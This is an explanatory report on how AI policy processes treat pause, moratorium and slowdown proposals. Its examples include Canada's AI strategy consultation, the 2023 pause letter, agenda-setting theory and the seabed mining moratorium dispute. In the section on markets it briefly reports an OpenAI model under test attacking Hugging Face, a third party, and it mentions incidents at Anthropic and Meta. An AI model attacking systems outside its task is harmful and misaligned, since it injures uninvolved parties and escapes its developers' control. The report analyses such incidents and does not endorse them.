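# How AI policy processes treat proposals to pause, slow or refuse AI

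## How governments make AI policy and what pause proposals ask for

In October 2025 the Canadian government held a 30-day public consultation on what the country should do about artificial intelligence (AI). One of its 26 questions began "What are the key barriers to AI adoption" and went on to ask how government and industry could speed up responsible uptake. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry, lists all the questions in its official summary, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). In its petition, *Pause on Generative AI in BC Schools*, the Vancouver group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces demands that British Columbia keep generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, out of classrooms and homework for two years. A parent who holds that view has no barriers to report in answer to the consultation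 question, since their own reluctance would count as the barrier.

AI policy covers government decisions about funding, promoting, regulating and using AI. Much of it concerns the adoption of AI by firms, public bodies and individuals. Proposals to hold back AI development have come from several sources. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a halt to the training of the most powerful models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for the means to slow AI development deliberately. Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged companies to slow down, and other major developers backed the call, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier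 development*. People disagree about whether the outcome of such proposals depends on their merits or on the policy process that handles them. Knowing where in that process an option can drop out of consideration helps to judge between these explanations.

### Where options enter and drop out

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions and options a decision-making body will consider. It happens at every stage of a policy process, often unannounced. Canada's latest round of AI policymaking had five stages: a strategic aim, a consultation, an expert body, an official summary and a decision.

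Governments set the aim of a policy first, and that aim determines which proposals count as ways to achieve it. According to ISED, the government asked in the consultation how to "accelerate the safe adoption of AI across the economy and public services". A scheme for testing AI products fits that aim easily, but a decision to leave AI out of schools does not, unless its supporters can argue that adoption there cannot yet be safe.

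Officials then publish a consultation paper, which contains their questions and usually some background. The background can itself contain a premise. In a later Canadian paper, ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, officials wrote that Canadians "will increasingly encounter AI in their daily lives". That forecast is probably sound, but it is also an example of inevitability framing, which describes a technology's spread as certain, so that only the response to it seems open to choice. The Vancouver parents objected to this framing in a submission quoted in Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*, where they wrote that the public conversation about AI "is driven by its inevitability".

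People can still write what they like in a free-text box, and some write in without using the form. The ministry received close to 300 papers and letters that did not directly respond to its questions. In an earlier federal consultation on how the public service might use AI, people told the government to keep it out of criminal justice, policy-making and hiring, according to iNFOnews.ca's *As Ottawa explores new uses for AI in the public service*.

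Other groups refuse to take part in official consultations. In 2025 a coalition of Canadian organisations and academics signed *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, an open letter on the website of the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA). The signatories wanted to ask whether a technology's deployment "justifies the cost". They declined to join the government's consultation and set up their own on "whether–and how–AI should be adopted" (BCCLA, *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI Today*, 2026). This let them keep their question, but their consultation's 65 submissions reached ministers on 30 March 2026, eight weeks after the official summary had come out.

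An expert body works from a remit, the written task its sponsor gives it. The Canadian government appointed a task force of 28 people and assigned them to eight themes. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, lists these as research and talent, adoption, commercialisation, investment, safety and public trust, skills, infrastructure, and security. No theme was devoted to whether or when to hold back on AI, so members could recommend that a sector wait, but only on their own initiative.

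Officials then summarise the answers, and some loss of detail is unavoidable. ISED had more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants, and it used four commercial language models to sort them into themes, with human reviewers checking the results. On adoption, ISED reports that concerns about "premature deployment" were "widespread" and that respondents urged a "cautious, evidence-based approach", but it does not say how many respondents raised these points. In the conclusion of the same document, ISED replaces the cautious approach with a "balanced" one that drives innovation, and no longer mentions premature deployment.

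The technology news site BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers. For *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, its reporters counted keywords and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 percent. These counts show what respondents were thinking about, but not how many wanted AI stopped or delayed anywhere, since a respondent who writes "ethical" may fully support adoption.

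The evidence suggests that the summary lost sharp opinions in general, not just calls for restraint. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, complains that the ministry flattened conflicting visions into "a false consensus". The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the summary with the task force's 32 reports and found that it also omitted warnings about Canada's slowness and softened several experts' calls to move faster. Geist used two AI chatbots to digest the reports, so his comparison has some of the weakness he criticises. The ministry did publish the raw answers and every expert report, and Scassa points out that this openness made the criticism possible.

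The last stage is the decision. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the new strategy, called "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, lists the strategy's six pillars, which include "protect Canadians" and "drive AI adoption".

When a decision leaves an option out, the default is whatever happens if nobody decides anything new. For AI, that usually means use keeps spreading, because a firm or a school board can start without waiting for a national strategy, while a halt requires somebody to act. An option left out at one level of government can still come back at another. PACES Vancouver's *We Need a Pause on AI* (2026) reports that 350 people signed the Vancouver parents' first petition, but the school board continued with its plan to put Microsoft's Copilot assistant in schools. The parents then turned to the provincial education ministry, which had already required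 boards to restrict mobile phones.

### Four kinds of restraint

In public debate, people use "pause", "moratorium" and "slowdown" almost interchangeably, and the Vancouver petitioners write "pause (moratorium)" for a single demand. But the proposals differ considerably in what they would stop, who would stop it, how long the halt would last, and what would end it.

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity. A moratorium is a pause that an authority or a profession imposes or agrees to, lasting until a set date or until certain conditions are met. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. Non-deployment is a decision not to use a system, or a kind of system, in a given setting, whether or not research continues.

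| Kind | What stops | Who stops it | For how long | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The AI companies | At least six months | No stated test | Future of Life Institute, 2023 |
| Moratorium | Students' use of generative AI in class and for homework | The provincial education ministry | Two years | The date; any later use must take account of a review of harms and parents' views | *Pause on Generative AI in BC Schools* |
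| Pacing | Nothing outright; automated AI research slows | Companies and states together | Open | No stated end | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Non-deployment | Use of AI in criminal justice, policy-making and hiring | The government that would use it | No term | A new decision | Respondents quoted by iNFOnews.ca |

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, differs most from the others because its signatories do not yet ask anyone to slow down. They are concerned about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. They argue that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Fully meeting this request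 would not necessarily slow AI development.

The conditions for ending a restraint matter as much as what it restricts, and they vary between proposals. A coalition led by the child-advocacy group Fairplay wants a five-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI in American and Canadian schools. Any product that fails safety testing in that time would face a permanent ban, according to Fortune (2026), so the moratorium could lead to permanent non-deployment of individual products. In New York, a majority of the City Council urged the mayor and the schools chancellor to pause the rollout of generative AI in public schools until rigorous safeguards are in place, according to OECD's *NYC Council Calls for Pause on AI Use in Public Schools* (2026). A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute goes furthest, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence with no end date.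 The prohibition would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

Those who want to keep a moratorium past its expiry date must make their case again, whereas if a moratorium ends on a condition, those who want to lift it must show that the condition has been met. If nobody is responsible for judging that, the moratorium may last indefinitely. An official who rejects "a pause" without further detail could be rejecting any of these.

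### What the 2023 letter asked for

The best-known proposal of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's open letter, dated 22 March 2023. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the letter's page shows more than 31,000 signatures.

The signatories' central demand was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. As a fallback, they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly, but they did not specify how quickly.

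During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write and adopt shared safety protocols for advanced AI. Outside experts would audit the protocols, which should make systems that follow them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted developers to help policymakers build up regulation much faster. The measures they proposed included new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

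Much of the argument that followed concerned things the signatories had not requested. Nine days later, Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the call did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market. It affected only the few developers able to train models "more powerful than GPT-4". In response to the objection that nobody knew what that phrase meant, the institute said that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some level, though it did not specify one.

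The proposal still had two weak points, its ending and its length. Six months was a minimum, but the letter contains no test for when training could resume and does not specify who would apply one. The protocols were to be developed during the pause, but the letter does not make finishing them a condition of restarting. On length, the institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But it also conceded that the governance measures on its list would take longer than six months, so the pause was too short for much of what it was supposed to allow. The institute replied that a pause could help to "channel the political will" for those measures.

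### Five checks for a serious hearing

It is hard to judge by impression whether a proposal lost on its merits or was never properly considered, because losing feels much the same to its supporters either way. In the following sections, an option has had a serious hearing if it passes five checks.

1. **An official document names the option.** A worry is not enough. "Premature deployment" is a complaint about timing; a two-year halt in schools is an option that officials could adopt or turn down.
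2. **The government or its advisers commission evidence on it.** The evidence has to concern the restraint itself: what it would cost, whether anyone could verify it, what rivals would do meanwhile. Studies of AI's dangers do not answer those questions.
3. **Its advocates can present it.** What counts is the opportunity. A group that boycotts an open process has not been shut out, though people may argue about whether thirty days and a form built around adoption amount to an opportunity.
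4. **The body is empowered to recommend it.** A panel whose remit is to speed up uptake may listen politely to the case for a halt and have no way of endorsing it.
5. **The decision-makers publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting it.** Without reasons, outsiders cannot tell rejection from neglect.

The five checks are this report's own. No government has agreed to meet them, and someone else might reasonably choose different ones, such as requiring a vote in a legislature. They assess how an option was considered, not whether the final decision was right. An option can pass all five and still rightly be rejected. For example, an inquiry might study a training pause carefully and find that nobody could enforce it, or that it would do more harm than good. Some supporters of restraint also see that danger. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* warns there that "a bad implementation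 can make things worse". A government can also rush into a moratorium after a scandal without meeting any of the checks, and the moratorium may turn out to have been right.

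## The view that policy processes exclude the pause option

Some critics of AI policymaking believe that proposals for restraint fail before anyone considers them. They argue that a government that asks only how to speed up adoption has already decided to adopt AI. A pause then fails the first of the five checks, because no official document names it, and the other four hardly matter. Officials may leave an option out without conspiring to do so, because their ministry exists to promote industry or because they assume that nobody serious wants it.

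A 2025 Canadian open letter, signed by BCCLA, 40 other organisations and 123 individuals, makes the charge most bluntly. The signatories objected to the survey's "leading language" and "predetermined framing". They accused the government of seeking public legitimacy for "an outcome already decided from behind closed doors", and called the consultation "a facade for manufacturing consent for a harmful preordained agenda". As evidence of the government's leanings, they cited AI minister Evan Solomon's statement that he intended to move away from "over-indexing" on harm prevention. Several signatories study technology and power, including the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Ron Deibert, director of the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, also signed (Citizen Lab, 2025).

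Their demands were more modest than their language. They wanted a deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a rewritten survey. They did not ask for a pause, and they warned that they did not all hold the same position on AI. The letter is therefore a complaint about who sets the question, and people who disagree about AI could share it.

In Scassa's calmer version of the argument, exclusion can happen without intent. She writes that short deadlines "favour those with time and resources", and small businesses and civil society groups have little of either. She also noticed that respondents had called for "strict regulation" and "strict liability laws", while officials' conclusions mentioned only "regulatory clarity" and streamlined frameworks. This looked to her like a "rather convenient consensus around where the government was likely heading". Scassa is writing about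 regulation, not a pause, but if official conclusions reflect calls for ordinary regulation this poorly, they would probably reflect calls for a moratorium no better.

### Theories of agenda power

Political scientists made this kind of argument long before AI policy existed. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider argued that every political organisation is better suited to some conflicts than to others, and he called organisation "the mobilization of bias". An industry ministry, for example, has programmes, budgets and contacts for helping firms take up new technology. It has staff to handle a request for adoption money, but it may have nobody responsible for considering a two-year halt, so a request for one can fail without anyone rejecting it.

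Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers in their own discipline who measured power by watching who won decisions missed the questions that never came up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they define "nondecision-making" as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They had presented the idea a year earlier as a second "face" of power, alongside the familiar one of winning an open contest.

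They also warn that results can be a misleading measure of power. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may see all of them pass, but that doesn't prove the president has power over Congress. Similarly, a government might accept every recommendation from an expert panel on AI because the members had already dropped the ones it would refuse. A proposal to pause AI could disappear this way without anyone vetoing it or any document recording that it was dropped.

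Bachrach and Baratz held that power requires some conflict. In their example, a sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man obeys because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised no power over him, even if the sentry is armed. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), argued that this definition misses the most effective kind of power, in which the powerful shape what people want so that no conflict arises. People who have heard for years that AI is inevitable may never think of asking for a halt, but they would be just as quiet if they simply liked AI. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know what people would want if nobody had influenced them, and there is no good way to find out.

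Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) raises a related objection to the idea of a nondecision, which is that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate covert control from a general bias in the system, and that their approach does not help empirical research. The distinction matters for AI policy because the two need different evidence. If a minister strikes a moratorium from a draft, there should be a witness or an earlier version. A survey built around adopting AI, however, may reflect only the habits of the ministry that wrote it.

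In a 2008 article on how societies appraise technology, the science policy scholar Andy Stirling distinguishes appraisals that "close down" a choice by ending in a single recommendation from those that "open up" a choice by presenting several defensible courses, with the assumptions and values that favour each. This test does not depend on anyone's motives. Stirling argues that public participation does not guarantee openness, because organisers can steer a citizens' panel towards one verdict as easily as they can steer a committee of experts. An adviser who wanted to open up the question of AI in schools would describe the conditions under which adoption, delay or refusal looks best, and leave ministers to choose in public.

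The political theorist Carol Bacchi argues that any proposed solution implies a problem, so she asks what problem a policy assumes. The Canadian government's question about barriers to adoption implies that the problem is slow uptake, while the open letter's question about cost implies that some uses are unjustified. Not deploying AI could solve the problem of unjustified uses but not slow uptake. Bacchi's method is good at exposing such premises, but it cannot settle whether they are wrong, and slow uptake may really be a problem.

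### The agenda-setter model

These theories leave open how much power agenda control gives when voters are well informed and free to vote as they like. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out an answer for local spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In many American school districts, only officials can propose a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If residents reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law, which may be zero. Residents who want a modest budget cannot propose one themselves, so they will vote for a large one if the alternative is no money for schools.

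The same reasoning applies to restrictions on AI. On a hypothetical scale from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a full halt), the ministry wants 2 and the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, wants 6. Everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal, and distance counts equally in both directions. Only the ministry may make a proposal, and if the proposal fails, the default stays in force.

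Call the median voter's ideal *m*, the default *q* and the proposal *x*. The median voter accepts the proposal if it is at least as close to the ideal as the default is:

|*x* − *m*| ≤ |*q* − *m*|

If the default is 0, it lies 6 points from what the median voter wants. A proposal of 2 is only 4 points away, so the ministry proposes 2 and wins. Now suppose that a moratorium at 8 is already in force, as biologists had for some experiments in the 1970s. The median voter is only 2 points from the default and will accept nothing outside the range from 4 to 8. The ministry would still like 2, but the best it can get is 4. (At exactly 4 the median voter is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes.)

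| Default | What the median voter accepts | Result when only the ministry proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 only | 6 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 |

In the last row, the default is a total ban, which is so far from what the median voter wants that the ministry can get everything it wants, as it could with no restriction. As Romer and Rosenthal put it, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat." A campaigner who expects the ministry to control the next proposal should therefore prefer a default close to the median voter's ideal over the strictest one available.

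Changing either the default or who may make proposals can change the result. If anyone may offer amendments, somebody will propose 6, which beats every alternative in a straight majority vote. With the default at 0, opening the agenda in this way moves the result from 2 to 6, whereas raising the default to 8 and leaving the ministry in control moves it only to 4. The ministry's advantage comes entirely from the rules, and it deceives nobody in any of these cases.

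Evidence suggests that the default also matters outside the model. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal studied a change in Oregon's school finance rules. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected a levy often fell back to a very low budget or to zero. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. This safety net "sharply limited" officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback.

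However, the model needs strong assumptions, which Romer and Rosenthal state openly. It assumes that there is a single vote, that everyone takes part, and that the officials know what each voter wants. It also assumes that voters do not trade favours or form coalitions, and that the law, rather than the officials, sets the default. The restriction example also places every policy on a single scale, so a two-year halt in schools and a cap on training runs would each be a number on that scale. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, writes that the approach "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

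Holding a series of votes instead of one can make the agenda setter stronger. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, each adapted to the policy left by the last vote. The setter then gets its favourite outcome whatever the original default, even when voters foresee this. The result requires a rich set of possible policies, and it does not carry over to the restriction scale. Once the ministry has moved a moratorium from 8 to 4, any further cut makes the median voter worse off. But real AI legislation has exemptions, dates and sectors to bargain over, so a moratorium already in force may protect its supporters less than it does in the example above.

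An open agenda is not always better, either. Romer and Rosenthal point out that open majority rule sometimes produces no decision, because each proposal can lose to another, while a controlled agenda always produces one. They add that a controlled agenda seems to limit the resources needed to reach a decision.

### The seabed mining dispute

Governments fought openly over the agenda itself at the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The ISA has a Council of 36 states and an Assembly of all its members (168 states and the European Union in 2023). It had issued exploration contracts but had never authorised commercial mining, for which the Council was still negotiating rules.

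In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru invoked a treaty provision called the two-year rule. Mongabay's *Deep-sea mining meetings conclude after stalemate on key agenda items* (2023) explains that this gave the ISA two years to finish its rules or deal with mining applications under whatever rules existed by then. The two years ran out on 9 July 2023 with the rules unfinished. In the model's terms, Nauru had changed the default, because mining might now go ahead without finished rules when previously it could not.

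Chile, France, Palau and Vanuatu, later joined by Costa Rica, tried to restore the previous default. They asked the Assembly of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to add an item to the agenda of its July 2023 meeting and attached a draft decision, which appears in the ISA's *Supplementary list of agenda items for the twenty-eighth session of the Assembly* (2023). The draft provided for a "precautionary recess", a moratorium under which the ISA would approve no plans for commercial mining until it had adopted all the relevant rules.

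The Assembly never debated the draft. On the opening day a Chinese delegate, Zhao Wenting, said that the draft and a German proposal for a review of the ISA were "not suitable" for the Assembly, and argued that a discussion might complicate the Council's work. Delegates then spent much of the week in closed talks. On 27 July China gave way on the German proposal but not on the moratorium. The Assembly did not adopt its agenda until 28 July, the last day of the meeting, and left the moratorium off it.

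China was the most vocal opponent, though probably not the only one. PINA, a Pacific news service, reports that China and Nauru blocked the motion, and that Mexico objected at first but then relented. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites media reports that South Korea, Russia and Norway also opposed it, and carries the Chinese foreign ministry's explanation that the item broke procedural rules. The official record, the International Seabed Authority's *Statement by the President on the work of the Assembly* (2023), names no country. It reports that "some delegations" considered the proposal incompatible with the Convention on the Law of the Sea, a related 1994 agreement and the Assembly's own rules.

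The objectors could succeed because the Assembly works by consensus. The 1994 agreement, which ChanRobles Virtual Law Library reproduces, lets a simple majority decide questions of procedure once efforts to reach consensus are exhausted. The ISA's account of the agenda dispute records no such vote, so a few determined objectors were enough. Their power differs from the ministry's in the model. Any ISA member can propose an item, but an objector can keep it off the agenda as long as nobody forces a vote.

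The choice of forum also mattered. China sits on the Council and wanted the issue left there. Palau's representative, Ilana Seid, told the Assembly on behalf of the five countries that "many of us are not council members", and complained that they had spent "hours and hours on procedural rules and matters".

On the last day, the Assembly agreed that the five countries could try again in 2024 under a new title that left out the two-year rule. In the International Seabed Authority's *Note verbale dated 19 April 2024 from the Permanent Mission of Chile* (2024), the group, now nine countries including Germany and Brazil, asked for a discussion that might lead to a general policy on protecting the marine environment. They attached no draft moratorium. This time the item went onto the provisional agenda, which the Assembly adopted on its first day.

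The advocates got their debate but lost it. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Statement by the President on the work of the Assembly* (2024), many delegations had concerns about the policy's timing, cost and overlap with the Council's work. They also questioned whether it was aimed at sustainable mining or a moratorium. A week of consultations produced no consensus. Agence France-Presse's *Deep sea mining opponents suffer major setback* (2024) lists China, Saudi Arabia and the African group of states among the opponents of the policy, many of which wanted the Council to decide. Chile withdrew the draft. Its representative, Salvador Vega Telias, proposed resuming the talks in 2025, but the Assembly refused that too.

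In 2023 the Assembly would not discuss a document that named a moratorium, but in 2024 it discussed one that didn't mention a moratorium. The proponents had met one of the five checks by giving up another. Chile's *Request for the inclusion of an agenda item* (2025) proposed the general policy again.

Losing the dispute over the agenda has not yet led to mining under the ISA. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reported in August that the ISA had still authorised no mining and that talks on the rules would continue into 2027. The greater threat to a moratorium may now come from outside the Assembly. The United States has begun its own licensing process without the ISA, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

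This case is very strong evidence for the view that policy processes screen out restraint. The option existed in writing, identifiable governments objected to discussing it, and their objections were largely procedural. It closely fits Bachrach and Baratz's definition of nondecision-making. The Canadian case is weaker because, although the survey was built around adoption, nobody has produced a draft from which an official removed a pause option.

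### Would the option have won?

An option missing from an agenda would not necessarily have won if it had been included. The seabed dispute illustrates this as well as exclusion. Vega Telias believed that most states supported Chile's text in 2024, but that text called only for a dialogue. AFP counted just over 30 countries that had called for a moratorium. Under the 1994 agreement, a moratorium put to the Assembly as a matter of substance would have needed two-thirds of the members present and voting, or 112 states at full attendance. More countries might have supported it, but it could easily have failed in a fair vote.

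The Canadian signatories' case has a similar gap. They cite polls in which between half and 85 percent of Canadians see AI as a threat, want it regulated or worry about its effects, but a person can hold all of those views and still oppose a pause.

The agenda-setter model illustrates the problem precisely. An outsider who knows that the default was 0 and that the ministry proposed 2 and won can infer only that the median voter's ideal is somewhere from 1 to 10, because any median voter in that range would find 2 at least as attractive as no restriction. If the ideal is 6, the ministry's control of the agenda kept out a much stricter policy that most voters preferred. If it is 2, that control made no difference. If it is 1, an open agenda would have produced less restriction than the ministry proposed.

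## The view that pause proposals were heard and lost on their merits

The simplest explanation for a proposal's defeat is that the people who could have adopted it thought it was a bad idea. By late 2026, leading American politicians and executives almost certainly knew about the idea of a pause. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters in September, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Amodei, who had urged companies to slow down, wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes the passage and disputes it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

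People who hold this view make two separate claims. One is that decision-makers knew of the pause proposals and had good reasons to reject them. The other is that an elected government is entitled to decide to promote adoption and consult only on how to do so, even if nobody has examined a pause. A government could be right about its authority to choose the question and wrong about the merits of a pause, or the reverse.

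### Rivals and China

Johnson's main reason was that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The argument predates the 2026 debate. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an early case for considering a slowdown, lists the standard objection that restraint would mostly hold back American and careful developers, so reckless ones would develop advanced AI first.

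Anton Leicht, who writes about international AI policy, addresses a version of this argument to people who fear a catastrophe. In *Press Play To Continue*, he argues that a pause by the United States alone would be the most harmful kind and the most likely to become law. Computing power, capital and talent would regroup elsewhere, beyond the reach of democratic governments. A treaty could prevent this, but a single country that refused to sign could attract the whole industry. Leicht doubts that Congress would pass a halt at all, but thinks that if it did, the law would probably come well before anyone could negotiate a treaty, because its supporters would want results before the next election.

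Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train their own models on the output of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and they can steal algorithms. Lifland and colleagues expect these companies to have less to copy if the best American models improve more slowly. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because Chinese developers also make progress of their own.

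Lifland accepts part of Johnson's premise. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Johnson's objection applies to a moratorium that doesn't let companies resume if China refuses. But Johnson also rejected one way of removing the danger he describes, a transnational agency to regulate AI. He did expect the American and Chinese presidents to make commitments to each other.

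Some people who would welcome a deal doubt that governments can reach one. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, told Tribe for *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (2026) that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer succeeded because there was a clear alternative and acting cost much less. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute.

The race argument also applies only in some cases. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptical members of the European Parliament point out that most leading developers are outside Europe. The problem with a national halt to training in countries without frontier developers is that it would stop very little. And competition with China gives a Vancouver school board hardly any reason to put a chatbot in a classroom this year rather than in two years.

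### Checking compliance

A pause that companies or countries could secretly break would reward whoever cheated. Some of the clearest doubts about verification come from people who want a slowdown. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log the chip-hours and purpose of every job it runs on its chips, then publish the share used to improve capabilities. In their illustration, pacing cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They concede that basic logging would be unreliable if companies had a strong motive to evade the limit, since they might, for instance, record research as customer service. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure. That error is small compared with the cut, but the system has not been tested on companies.

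Outside inspectors would need access to company records, and recent experience with such access is mixed. METR, an independent evaluator, assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's staff had seen this evidence, but the public cannot check it. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so inspectors may see the records and still be unsure what they mean.

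Companies have offered more openness. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). These offers make the objection less persuasive for a pause among willing American companies, but they do little to answer it for a pause that depends on inspecting data centres in China.

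### Markets and leading firms

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, refused to join the September calls for a slowdown. He argued that market incentives and legal liability were the best safeguards (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he said, so labs have a natural incentive to fix the problem. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Both men lead companies that would lose money if AI development slowed, which is a reason to examine their arguments carefully but does not refute them.

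Customers punish products that fail them, but they have less reason to punish harm to someone else. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was not the customer. Liability can deter that sort of harm if courts can trace it and the company can afford to pay. It works poorly for a catastrophe too large for any company to compensate.

Another objection is that a pause would protect the leading companies. *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire, compares the pause Senator Bernie Sanders wants to India's License Raj, the decades when companies needed government permits to produce or expand. Large firms survived by hiring lawyers and making friends in government, and the permits gave them an advantage over smaller competitors. The piece predicts that a pause would likewise create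 a "regulatory moat".

How much a pause would favour established AI companies depends on what it restricts. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. That would favour companies that already own them, because newcomers could not build their own. A ban on training models above a given capability would stop the leaders at that level but let weaker competitors catch up to it. The objection that a pause protects established companies is therefore much stronger against the data-centre bill than against the kind of pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

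Coordination among companies raises a separate problem under competition law. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg cited competition as a reason for staying out, and that plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals now use the same argument. A legal limit would largely avoid this problem, since companies would be obeying a statute instead of an agreement among themselves.

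### The cost of delay

In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responds to a letter in which Sanders asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause. Sanders had cited Stanford scientists' use of AI to help create new viruses. Londoño points out that these viruses kill bacteria, including ones that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, and so might treat infections that drugs cannot. He expects a pause to block other medical advances, along with gains in farming, public services and new businesses. He also argues that defenders against cyberattacks need the strongest models to stay ahead, and that a pause would give attackers time to catch up.

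*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, goes further and compares stopping AI to halting technology, on the grounds that it would shut off nearly all growth. A commenter replied that if AI stayed at its 2027 level of intelligence, annual growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent as people adapted existing systems to robotics and other work. Both figures are guesses, but the commenter draws an important distinction, since a pause in training leaves existing models in use. Many of Londoño's examples, such as better public services, may need wider use of today's AI more than a stronger model. His point about cyber defence is harder to answer this way, because it concerns frontier models.

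A simple comparison shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a pause lasts *T* years and costs society *B* in lost benefits each year. It reduces the probability of a catastrophe by Δ*p*, and the catastrophe would cost *L*. Leaving other effects aside, the pause is worthwhile if:

Δ*p* × *L* > *B* × *T*

If the catastrophe would be as bad as losing the benefits for 1,000 years, a one-year pause breaks even when it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who expects a pause not to lower the risk at all will reject it, however small the lost benefits. Londoño's view is close to that, because he attributes the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to badly configured tests, which the companies can fix without a pause.

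### What a pause would be for

Whether a pause lowers the risk depends on what people do with the time. The economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he sees no strong grounds for expecting "dramatic gains" soon in people's ability to control AI. If he is right, developers would restart with roughly the same knowledge they had when they stopped.

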